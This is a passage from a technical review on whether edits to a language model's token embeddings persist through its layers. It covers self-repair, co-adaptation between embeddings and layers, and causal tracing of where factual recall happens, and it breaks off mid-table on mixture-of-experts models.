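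The earliest changes worked best, and changes made after about the tenth layer had no detectable influence on the answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if each layer absorbed a bit more of a disturbance. Part of the reason may be that a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the residual stream in later layers, where the stream is longer. The early changes also made the model more inclined to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

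A disturbance can therefore fade in its original direction while growing overall. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, write the disturbance after several layers as

δ_after = (1 + q) · δ_before + r

where r is at right angles to δ_before. If q is −0.5, the layers have cancelled half of the original disturbance. If r is also as long as δ_before, the total is still about 12% longer than it was. The length alone doesn't determine the effect on the answer, because r may point towards the direction that raises the answer's score or away from it.

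Hu and colleagues tested whether the direction of a change matters, using questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly as first worded but incorrectly after a rewrite. At one layer, they shifted the final token's attention output toward its value for the original question. This restored the correct answer in 13 of 27 cases, while 108 attempts with random shifts of the same size restored none. They reworded prompts rather than editing embeddings, but a random embedding edit seems likely to be weak for a similar reason.

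Training may make models especially sensitive to a few directions. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied the derivatives of all the blocks together, as in the product above, and estimated how many directions account for most of the result. They found about 7 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 6 of 2,560 in Gemma 4 E4B. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the concentration. If seven directions accounted for nearly all of the effect in Llama, an edit within them would have about 24 times the effect of a random edit of the same length.

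Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions survive from one end of the network to the other, but their measure can't show this. The measure would also come out at about seven if a network stretched seven directions a thousandfold and passed all the others on unchanged, without absorbing any. They also ran each block on one token at a time, which leaves out every route through attention to another position, including the one by which an edit to "Tower" could change the answer "Paris".

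### Small edits and sudden jumps

A model may hardly react to small changes and then react strongly to a slightly larger one. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the stream after the first layer at the last position of each prompt, calling the two vectors A and B. Then they ran the first prompt with A replaced by

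A + α(B − A)

and raised α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps.

For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. When the prompts were similar, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the output changed fairly steadily, which suggests that both vectors lay in one region. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and sharpened during training. Untrained models had almost no flat stretches. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

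If embeddings behave the same way, a weak edit could have almost no visible effect while a slightly stronger edit in the same direction changes the answer completely. Researchers would then learn little about an edit by testing it at only one strength. The flat stretches are consistent with the proportional growth that Jaca and colleagues measured, since a response can be proportional to a tiny change and still be small.

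However, Janiak and colleagues altered the stream after the first layer, and only at the last position. An embedding edit also has to pass through the first layer, and it often affects an earlier position. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed models embeddings that lay between those of two tokens. The models treated these as meaningful inputs, distinct from both tokens. So models don't always treat a vector between two words as one or the other, and the regions around embeddings may have less distinct boundaries than those after the first layer.

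### Self-repair after removing attention heads

The best-known evidence that later components make up for earlier damage comes from work on attention heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, first calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct token's score on the direct route. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, ran the rest of the model, and computed

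self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, replacing its output should lower the score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, on ordinary text.

Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If S is the number it divides by before the replacement and S′ the number afterwards, then, with no other component reacting,

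change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

A head that helps to predict the correct token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Removing its output shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. Suppose the score is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Averaged over many layers, this mechanism made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

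Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to neurons in the MLP layers that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. Suppose that a head adds x to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. When the head's output is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of the effect on a given prompt, but they are not always the same ones. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

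The repair is partial on average and very uneven. For the same head, it can be absent on one token and so strong on another that the model does better without the head. But for many heads in the early layers, replacing their output did more damage than the loss of their direct effect alone, because later components also performed worse.

Little of this applies to embeddings. Neurons that cancel part of an embedding's contribution might also cancel part of what an edit adds, which could weaken the edit. But the final normalisation compensates only when the residual stream gets shorter, and adding noise to a vector usually makes it longer. An edit to "Tower" has no direct effect on the answer, so the measure isn't useful there. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

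Removing a head leaves the information it was using in the residual stream, so a later head may be able to do the same job. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair happens this way. An embedding edit instead changes the vector that every layer at that position works from, so only the surrounding text can supply what is missing. If only the embedding for "Tower" is damaged, the model may still identify the building from the tokens of "Eiffel", but if all the tokens of a name are damaged, it may have nothing left to repair the name with. Causal tracing ruins an answer by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, then restores single internal states. This method works only because later layers fail to undo such damage.

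### Traces of the original word

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found traces of a prompt's wording throughout the depth of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which suggests that later layers do not fully absorb differences between embeddings. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with another sentence that used many of the same words but meant something different. A model that represented only meaning would place the paraphrase closest. Shared words caused errors at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Further training for conversation or for judging similarity of meaning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

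Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the input token from the hidden state at its position. This was easy in the first layers and hardest around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Because each layer can use only what the previous layers left in the residual stream, the recovery implies that the middle layers kept the information in a form the classifiers could not decode well.

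This is good evidence against complete absorption, but it concerns the large differences between real words. A network could turn a slightly altered "Paris" back into the usual one and still keep "Paris" distinct from "Rome" at every layer. The results are therefore stronger evidence against later layers absorbing a swap than against them absorbing a little noise.

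## How do later layers come to depend on the embeddings they were trained with?

Later layers absorb only part of a change to an embedding, so the argument against editing depends on its third claim, that the layers are adapted to the original vectors. Parts of a network that train together come to depend on each other's exact form, so changing one part alone can stop them from working together. This is usually called co-adaptation. There is good evidence for it, but it predicts a different kind of failure from the other two claims, and the layers can work with very different embeddings if training has fitted those embeddings to the layers.

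### Dropout and split networks

The term "co-adaptation" entered deep learning through research on overfitting. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) were worried about units that are useful only alongside several other specific units. Such a combination can fit the training data very well but fail on new data. Their remedy, dropout, switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half on every training example, so no unit can rely on another being present. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, this reduced a network's errors from 160 to about 130. They compared dropout to a theory that sexual reproduction breaks up sets of co-adapted genes and so favours genes that work in many combinations.

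In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer image classifier, kept its first few layers fixed, reset the rest to random weights, and retrained those on the same images. The retrained network matched the original's accuracy when they kept one or two layers, but was less accurate when they kept three to six, especially four or five. Letting the kept layers train as well removed the drop. They concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had co-adapted, meaning that their features fitted together in a way the upper layers could not relearn alone.

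Separating an embedding matrix from the layers above it is most like Yosinski and colleagues' split after the first layer, where the upper layers relearned the fit with no loss in performance. But they retrained the upper layers, whereas a post-hoc edit leaves those layers unchanged. An edit can therefore break a fit that retraining would easily have restored.

Large language models now generally train without dropout, so nothing in their training discourages co-adaptation in this way. But Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that BERT models trained without dropout were easier to edit with MEND, which changes facts by altering weights, than models trained with it. The two were about equally easy to edit with ReFT, which alters hidden states. They hypothesize that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact,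 all of which an editor then has to change. They didn't edit token embeddings, but their result is a reason not to treat co-adaptation as only an obstacle to editing.

### A model with two numbers per token

A very small linear model shows where the dependence comes from. Give each token an embedding e with two components, and let the rest of the network be a matrix W of reading weights, with one row per possible answer. The scores are

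s = W e

Suppose the embedding for "France" is (1, 0), the row of W for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (0, 1). Then "France" gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "Rome" a score of 0.

Now let R be a rotation. Rotating the embeddings changes e to Re, and rotating the rows of W changes W to WRᵀ. If we do both, the scores are

(W Rᵀ)(R e) = W (RᵀR) e = W e

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The model behaves exactly as before, although every number in it may have changed. If we rotate only the embeddings, the scores become W R e, which is generally different:

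| Change | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding rotated by 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Embedding rotated by 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Embedding rotated by 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Embedding and reading weights both rotated by 90° | 1 | 0 |

So the direction of an embedding means nothing by itself. It matters only in relation to the weights that read it.

Training creates this relation because each side's gradient contains the other side. Take a single answer with reading weights w, a score s = w·e and a target score t, and let the loss be ½(s − t)². The gradients are

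∂loss/∂e = (s − t) w

∂loss/∂w = (s − t) e

When the score is too low, gradient descent moves the embedding in the direction of the reading weights and vice versa. The target applies only to the score, so neither vector has a correct position of its own. For example, suppose the embedding is e = (1, 0), the reading weights are w = (0.6, 0.8) and the target is 1. The score is their dot product, 0.6. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives e = (1.12, 0.16) and w = (0.8, 0.8), which raises the score to 1.02 and shrinks the angle between the two vectors from 53 to 37 degrees.

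If we rotate both starting vectors by R, both gradients rotate by R as well, and so does the entire training run. The direction of the final vectors therefore depends on the random starting values, not on the data. Two such models could train on the same text and give the same answers, yet the "France" vector from one could be useless in the other.

During training, a token's embedding gets a gradient only from examples that contain the token, while the reading weights get one from every example. The reading weights therefore fit the embedding table as a whole, so a token that the model has never seen will work if its embedding has the right dot products with them.

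### Which rotations are free in a transformer

In the linear model, a change to the weights can cancel any invertible matrix A applied to the embeddings, since (WA⁻¹)(Ae) = We. A can be a rotation, or it can stretch some directions and shrink others. Normalisation rules out most matrices other than rotations, because an uneven stretch changes different vectors' lengths by different factors, which no fixed weight matrix can undo.

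Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so RMSNorm rescales it by the same factor as before. The next weight matrix can then undo the rotation, and it can also account for the learned scale γ. Layer normalisation also removes the component along the all-ones vector **1**, so the next matrix can fully undo a rotation only if it leaves that direction unchanged. In GPT-2 small, this still allows any rotation of the other 767 dimensions.

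A rotation preserves the model's behaviour only if it is applied to everything that writes to the residual stream or reads from it, including any position vectors, every layer and the unembedding matrix. Tied embeddings restrict the choice of rotation further, because the matrix applied after the final γ is also the embedding matrix, so no separate weights can compensate for γ. Unless the entries of γ are equal, most rotations then change the scores.

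Editing only the embedding matrix satisfies none of these conditions. It is an uncoordinated change, like those in the middle rows of the table above.

### Damage instead of indifference

Under absorption, a large edit should change little, whereas under co-adaptation it should produce wrong answers, because the unchanged weights now receive a vector they don't fit. If replacing an embedding with a distant random vector doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is evidence for absorption (or that the token doesn't matter to the prompt) and against a strong dependence on the original embedding.

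Co-adaptation also doesn't imply that small edits have little effect. In the linear model, an edit δ changes a score by w·δ. For a given length of δ, the effect is largest when δ points along w and zero when the two are at right angles. In 768 dimensions, a random edit typically has about 1/28 of the effect of an equally long edit along w. Noise can therefore have little effect on a particular answer even when nothing in the model compensates for it. The reading weights that make a large random edit harmful also determine the directions in which a small targeted edit should work.

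Researchers have studied how strictly the later layers of a real transformer depend on its embeddings by freezing either the layers or the embeddings and training the other.

### Layers that adapt to a fixed table

A model's layers can adapt to embeddings that are unrelated to meaning. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, built an embedding matrix from pictures of the tokens. He drew each token as a bitmap, resized it to 32 by 32 pixels and flattened it into 1,024 numbers. He then converted these vectors into embeddings using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, scaled them to length 1 and kept them fixed throughout training. Because the analysis kept as many components as there were pixels, it did little more than centre and rotate the pixel vectors. Tokens in the resulting matrix cluster by features such as their length in characters,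 so the related meanings of "king" and "queen" don't place them near each other.

Bochkov trained models of up to 0.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion tokens. The 0.5-billion-parameter English and Russian model had almost the same loss curve as an otherwise identical model with trainable embeddings, so its layers evidently learned to use fixed embeddings made from pictures of words.

He also reports that the frozen model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (22.29% against 11.37%). He attributes this to interference in ordinary models, whose embeddings have to represent both the form and the meaning of a token. But both models scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options, so the gap probably reflects how often each one produced a valid answer more than how well it reasoned.

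Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, did a similar experiment with random embeddings in a Turkish–English translation model. Freezing them lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.3 to 22.6, and the layers needed 26 passes through the data instead of 19. When he cut the embeddings' width from 1,024 to 128, freezing them lowered the score by more, from 22.9 to 18.9.

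Bogoychev found the reverse for language modelling, where the embeddings were the most important part to train. This seems to contradict Bochkov's loss curves. Bogoychev's models tie the output layer to the embeddings, which may explain much of the difference, because freezing the embeddings also fixes the directions that determine the scores.

These experiments show that a network doesn't need any particular set of embeddings at the start of training, but it may still need the ones it has at the end. Bochkov's layers adapted to the pictures over billions of tokens, so swapping in another embedding table afterwards would presumably ruin the model.

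### Embeddings that adapt to random layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, did the reverse. They gave two-layer transformers random weights, froze the layers, and trained only the embeddings (including vectors for position) and the unembedding matrix. With vectors of 1,024 components, the models reached 100% on all four of their main tasks. The results changed when they trained only one side:

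| Task | Both sides trained | Only embeddings trained | Only unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199, new sums | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The middle column is the most relevant to editing. On three of the tasks, training the input vectors alone made a random network with a random unembedding matrix give the right answer every time. This would be impossible if attention, the MLP layers and normalisation tended to cancel their input. The position vectors mattered too. When Zhong and Andreas froze them and trained the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix, accuracy on ten-digit addition was only 48.5%.

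They attribute the results to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many different things in different directions, and training moves the embeddings into a few directions where the network already computes something useful. In the modular addition models, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance of the embeddings, compared with 42% in fully trained models. The embeddings for the numbers lay on circles in both kinds of model.

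The method needs a wide network. With 16 components instead of 1,024, accuracy fell to 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on finding a value. The method also works much less well for language. On simple children's stories, the best random transformer had a loss of 2.64, against 1.35 for a fully trained one, and was about as good as a fully trained model with vectors of only 32 components. Its stories were mostly grammatical but wandered. It memorised only 4.5% of arbitrary associations, against 80.5% for a fully trained model. Bogoychev's translation model did worse still when he trained only its embeddings, with a BLEU score of 4.4. So embeddings can change a fixed network's behaviour a lot, but they can't make up for everything its layers have not learned.

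### A new table for a trained network

An editor works with trained layers, which are adapted to a particular table. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, replaced that table completely. They wanted an English model to work in other languages, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a BERT model on English text.
2. They froze its layers and trained a new set of token embeddings, from scratch, on text in a second language.
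3. They went back to the English embeddings, froze those, and trained the layers on an English task.
4. They swapped in the second language's embeddings and tested the model on the same task in that language, without any further training.

The fourth step edits almost every row in the embedding table after training. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the basic method averaged 67.8% over 15 languages, including English. Comparable models trained on both languages together averaged 71.1%, and guessing would get about 33%. The layers had never trained on the second language, so they must be able to work with a much wider range of vectors than the English ones, provided those vectors have the right relation to the weights.

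That relation is difficult to get right. Artetxe and colleagues also trained simple word vectors for each language, rotated the other language's vectors onto the English ones, and trained an English BERT on top of the fixed English vectors. They then replaced the English vectors with the rotated ones. The best version of this approach averaged 60.1% on XNLI. On XQuAD, a harder test that requires finding an answer in a paragraph, it scored 39.5, against 61.1 for the basic version of the four-step method. Aligning two embedding tables by rotation therefore partly works, but embeddings trained through the frozen layers fit those layers better.

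The researchers tried to reduce the mismatch between the third and fourth steps by adding random noise to the embeddings while training on the English task, so that the layers would depend less on exact vectors. Together with separate position vectors for each language, this raised the XNLI average to 70.0% but lowered scores on two other classification tests. The models with separate position vectors also did badly on XQuAD in Turkish and Hindi, scoring 16.2 and 19.3, although the same pretrained models did reasonably well on XNLI.

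The method also seems to depend on the network having originally been trained on only one language. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that training random new embeddings under the frozen layers of XLM-R, a multilingual model, gave much worse results than leaving the model unchanged. It suggests that different scripts occupy different parts of XLM-R's embedding space, and that embeddings all initialized from the same random distribution don't end up where the frozen layers can use them.

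Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, measured how much text is needed to train new embeddings that work with a model's existing layers. They discarded the English embeddings of an English RoBERTa model, froze its layers and trained new English embeddings on samples of different sizes. With plenty of text, accuracy on English sentence pairs was close to 80%. With fewer than about 10 million tokens, it fell steeply towards chance. The original embeddings had fitted the frozen layers, so suitable embeddings were known to exist, but a small sample wasn't enough to find a good substitute.

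They then tried to make the layers less dependent on one table. While training a new model, they reset all its token embeddings to random values every 1,000 updates and left the layers alone. The loss jumped at each reset and then came down again as the new embeddings and the layers adjusted. The jumps are direct evidence that the layers could not use, or ignore, an arbitrary table. (RoBERTa ties its embeddings, so each reset also destroyed the output table, which accounts for some of the jump.)

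The repeated resets made the layers easier to fit with new embeddings. With 5 million tokens of text in each new language, the model trained with resets averaged 62.7% on XNLI, against 53.3% for a model trained normally. The gain was largest for languages unlike English. Thai rose from 35.3% to 59.7%, while Vietnamese fell slightly. English dropped by one point, to 85.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that normal training produces shortcuts in the layers that work only with particular embeddings, and that resets remove them. They didn't identify any such shortcut, but the scores suggest that the strength of co-adaptation depends on the training procedure. Applying the same edit to a few embedding rows in both models would test whether the resets also make a network more tolerant of edits.

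### Moving layers between models

If layers are adapted to each other as well as to the embeddings, moving some of them into another model should make that model perform worse. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) compares two versions of a 22-layer French medical model, both trained from the same starting model. The first trained throughout on filling in masked words, while the second spent most of its training predicting the next word before returning to masked words. On a test of classifying clinical cases, the first scored 32.8 and the second 39.9.

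They copied groups of layers from the better version into the worse one:

| Layers copied | Score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 0% |
| First 8 | 31.9 | −12% |
| Middle 7 | 35.3 | 35% |
| Last 7 | 32.4 | −6% |

Copying the improved first eight layers into the other model made it slightly worse. This is the most surprising result, because those layers had to change during training. In a separate experiment, freezing them during the next-word phase removed most of the benefit across eight tasks, while freezing the middle layers hardly mattered. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the decline after copying to a mismatch with the later layers, which had co-adapted with a different set of early layers.

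The losses of 0.9 and 0.4 points are small enough to be noise, since they come from three runs on one task. The better evidence is that no transplant recovered more than about a third of the gap. None of the transplants wrecked the model, however. The two versions had a common ancestor, so their residual streams probably still used roughly the same directions. Layers from a model with a different random initialization would not have this advantage. The transplants also did not change the embeddings, so they show co-adaptation between layers and only suggest what might happen with embeddings.

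### A repair that left the embedding in place

Behaviour that depends on a token can also change completely while the token's embedding stays the same. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) gives the example of a Spanish cybersecurity model with 1.1 billion parameters that was supposed to call external tools, such as a search of known software vulnerabilities. To call one, the model had to begin its reply with a special tool-call token, but it almost never did. On six examples where the reply should have begun with this token, the model gave it an average probability of about 0.0009.

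Santillana trained the whole model for another 2,202 steps on conversations, tool calls and worked reasoning. The token's probability rose to more than 0.996 on the examples he checked, and the share of well-formed calls on 269 training examples rose from 10% to 96%. But the token's embedding turned by less than a fifth of a degree (cosine similarity 0.999996). Because the model has tied embeddings, the direction that determines the token's score barely moved either. Santillana concludes that the embedding had been usable all along, and that the other layers had learned to produce vectors that matched it in the right contexts.

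In terms of the linear model, W changed and e did not. The model behaved very differently with the same embedding, but the embedding had little opportunity to change because the model stores its weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three decimal digits of precision. A single training step was at least six times too small to change an embedding entry of typical size after rounding. After the repair, 97.7% of the entries in the table were identical to the last bit, and most of those that had changed were very small numbers, which bf16 stores in finer steps. Weights in the attention layers did move, by about one degree in the matrices that Santillana compared.

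He points out that this is not a controlled comparison. The embeddings were allowed to train but were effectively frozen, so the repair shows that changing the other weights was enough. It can't show what the embeddings would have done with a larger learning rate or a more precise number format, or that editing the embedding would have failed. Because the table is tied, moving the token's row towards the final vectors at the start of a reply would have raised the token's score there, though probably also in replies where no tool call belonged.

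## Where in the network is a fact looked up?

Santillana's repair changed what a model did with a token without changing the token's embedding, so other layers must do much of the processing that turns an embedding into an answer. For facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, most of the evidence suggests that the lookup happens in the first half of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Identifying the subject there depends on the embeddings, but much of the model's stored information about the subject seems to enter the residual stream only afterwards. An embedding edit therefore changes the input to the lookup but not the lookup itself, which makes the edit's effects hard to control but not necessarily small.

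### Causal tracing in three runs

The usual way to find the lookup is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced in 2022 along with ROME. It starts by damaging embeddings. The researchers took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and ran GPT-2 XL on each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all its hidden states.
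2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of every token in "The Space Needle" and leaves the other words alone.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but replaces one hidden state, at one layer and one token, with the saved state from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there.

The experimenter repeats the third run for every layer and token. If P is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run and P\*ₛ its probability after restoring state s, then

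total effect of the noise = P − P\*

indirect effect of state s = P\*ₛ − P\*

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. It cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, which is less than a third of the original value. (The original value is low partly because they counted a fact as known if the model's continuation named the right answer before any other capitalised word, even if other words came first.)

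Restoring a late-layer state at the last token of the prompt brings the answer back, as expected, because the prediction is computed from that state. The new finding was a second group of states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Restoring one of these, at around layer 15 of 48, raised the average probability to 15.0% according to the paper's appendix, or to about 17% based on the gain of 8.7 percentage points given in the main text. A single vector therefore recovered between a third and a half of the probability lost to the noise. Choosing the best layer for each prompt raised the average to 19.5%, although some of that extra gain comes from picking the highest of many results.

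They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

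The best evidence for a lookup comes from a variation on the third run. The researchers restored a state at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this difference. A clean vector from a low layer therefore helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it, while one from a higher layer already contains most of what those layers would have added.

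These results show that the embeddings are a necessary input, since damaging them removed most of the model's ability to answer even though every weight was intact. They also show that the model does an important part of the lookup after the embeddings, in layers that an embedding edit doesn't change.

The last token of the name is usually decisive, but not always. In a prompt about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important states were at "Mitsubishi", and in one about who makes Windows Media Player, they were at "Windows". Editing the embedding row for "Electric" would probably do little to change the model's answer about the company's headquarters.

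### From a name to an attribute

Later studies have described the steps before and after the lookup. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the usual account, which has three stages. Early attention layers combine information from a name's tokens at its last token. MLP layers at that token then add attributes of the subject (enrichment). Finally, attention at the end of the prompt selects the attribute needed to complete it. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the position of "Tower" would first receive information from "Eiffel", then gain attributes such as Paris and iron, and "Paris" would then pass to the position of "in".

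Much of the evidence for the last stage comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Geva, Bastings and colleagues. They blocked attention between chosen positions and checked when this made the prediction worse. They found two critical points, one where information from the relation words ("is in") reaches the last position and a later one where information from the subject does. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) summarises their findings as early MLP layers enriching the subject and attention heads extracting the attribute.

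In GPT-type models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the MLP layers at "Tower" have no access to the words "is in" that follow. They can't select the location and leave out the material, the height or the architect, so they presumably have to add many attributes at once. An edit to the embeddings of "Eiffel" and "Tower" changes the input these layers use to look up all of these attributes, while an editor usually wants to change only one.

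In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the middle stage neuron by neuron for a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They reduced the lookup to five MLP layers taken from a pretrained language model, which gave the right sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered set. So for this kind of fact, a small part of the network does most of the lookup. But the team could not work out how the neurons in those layers do it, and considered the more ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

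Athletes' names also show why a fact can be hard to change by editing a row of the embedding matrix. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is strongly associated with basketball on its own, since many other people have those names. The sport is associated with the full name, which the model represents only after attention has combined information from the two tokens. Changing either row would also affect how the model handles everyone else who shares that name.

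### How many layers does one fact need?

Hochman and colleagues tested how much processing a subject needs before the model can answer. For each of two models, they took 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and copied the state of the name's tokens at one layer into all the later layers, so that no later layer could add anything at those positions. If the model still answered "German", the necessary processing was complete by that layer.

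On average this happened at layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. The procedure also tests whether the embeddings alone are enough by copying them into every layer. This rarely worked, and the overwhelming majority of facts needed at least two layers of processing after the embedding. This is fairly direct evidence that the embeddings are not sufficient, though it may slightly overstate the case. Later attention layers normally receive a processed vector, so some failures could come from giving them a raw embedding rather than from missing information.

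The researchers next looked for layers that a fact could do without. They gave a layer the states of a different name, such as Bill Gates, and left it out of the path if the model still answered "German". The results for the two models were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps needed, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
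| Facts with a second working path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

No single layer holds a typical fact, and most facts can reach the answer by more than one path. Hochman and colleagues point out that the model may not normally use the alternative paths, because they found these only by intervening.

This redundancy should help the model withstand damage in the middle of the network, but every path starts from the embeddings of the name. Editing those embeddings changes the input to all the paths at once, without the need to find each one, though the paths might respond differently to the edit.

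*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports similar redundancy among individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so their contributions could be understood. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron seems to supply a name used in several facts rather than store any one of them.

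By contrast, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, identified small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and used them to steer the model. The two results are compatible because adding one strong contribution for a different answer can be enough to change the output, whereas breaking a fact requires removing enough of the contributions that support it, which may come from many places.

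### Do other architectures work the same way?

The 2022 experiments used GPT-type models. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), using 100 facts that the models answered correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect, as before. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs mattered more, and the researchers concluded that these models store factual associations in their early attention modules.

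Their second test's results conflicted with the first's. After restoring a state, they reset one module's output to its corrupted value and measured how much of the recovery disappeared. In GPT and LLaMA, most of the recovery depended on the early MLP layers. In Qwen and DeepSeek, resetting the early attention layers made hardly any difference, even though restoring them had helped so much. Choe and colleagues suspected that this test failed to suppress attention properly, so in a third test they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Like the first test, this one pointed to attention in the Qwen models.

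The attention results have another possible explanation. The noise damages every token of the name, and a clean attention output at the last token restores information about the earlier ones. So a large effect could mean that the model uses early attention to assemble the name and retrieves the attributes later. Setting attention to zero would also prevent the model from assembling the name, so the third test doesn't resolve which explanation is right. Under either one, the model still has to process the name further after the embeddings. The DeepSeek model in the main comparison is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, so it is weak evidence that the results hold in a second model family.

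Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the recovery after restoring such a layer comes from one expert or from the whole selected group.

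They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject's embeddings and measured the gap between the score of the right answer and that of a chosen wrong one. Using 128 facts, they selected a layer and an expert that seemed important, then tested both on another 128:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 2 |
| Layer tested | 44 | 19 |
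| Gain in the score gap from restoring the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring one expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |

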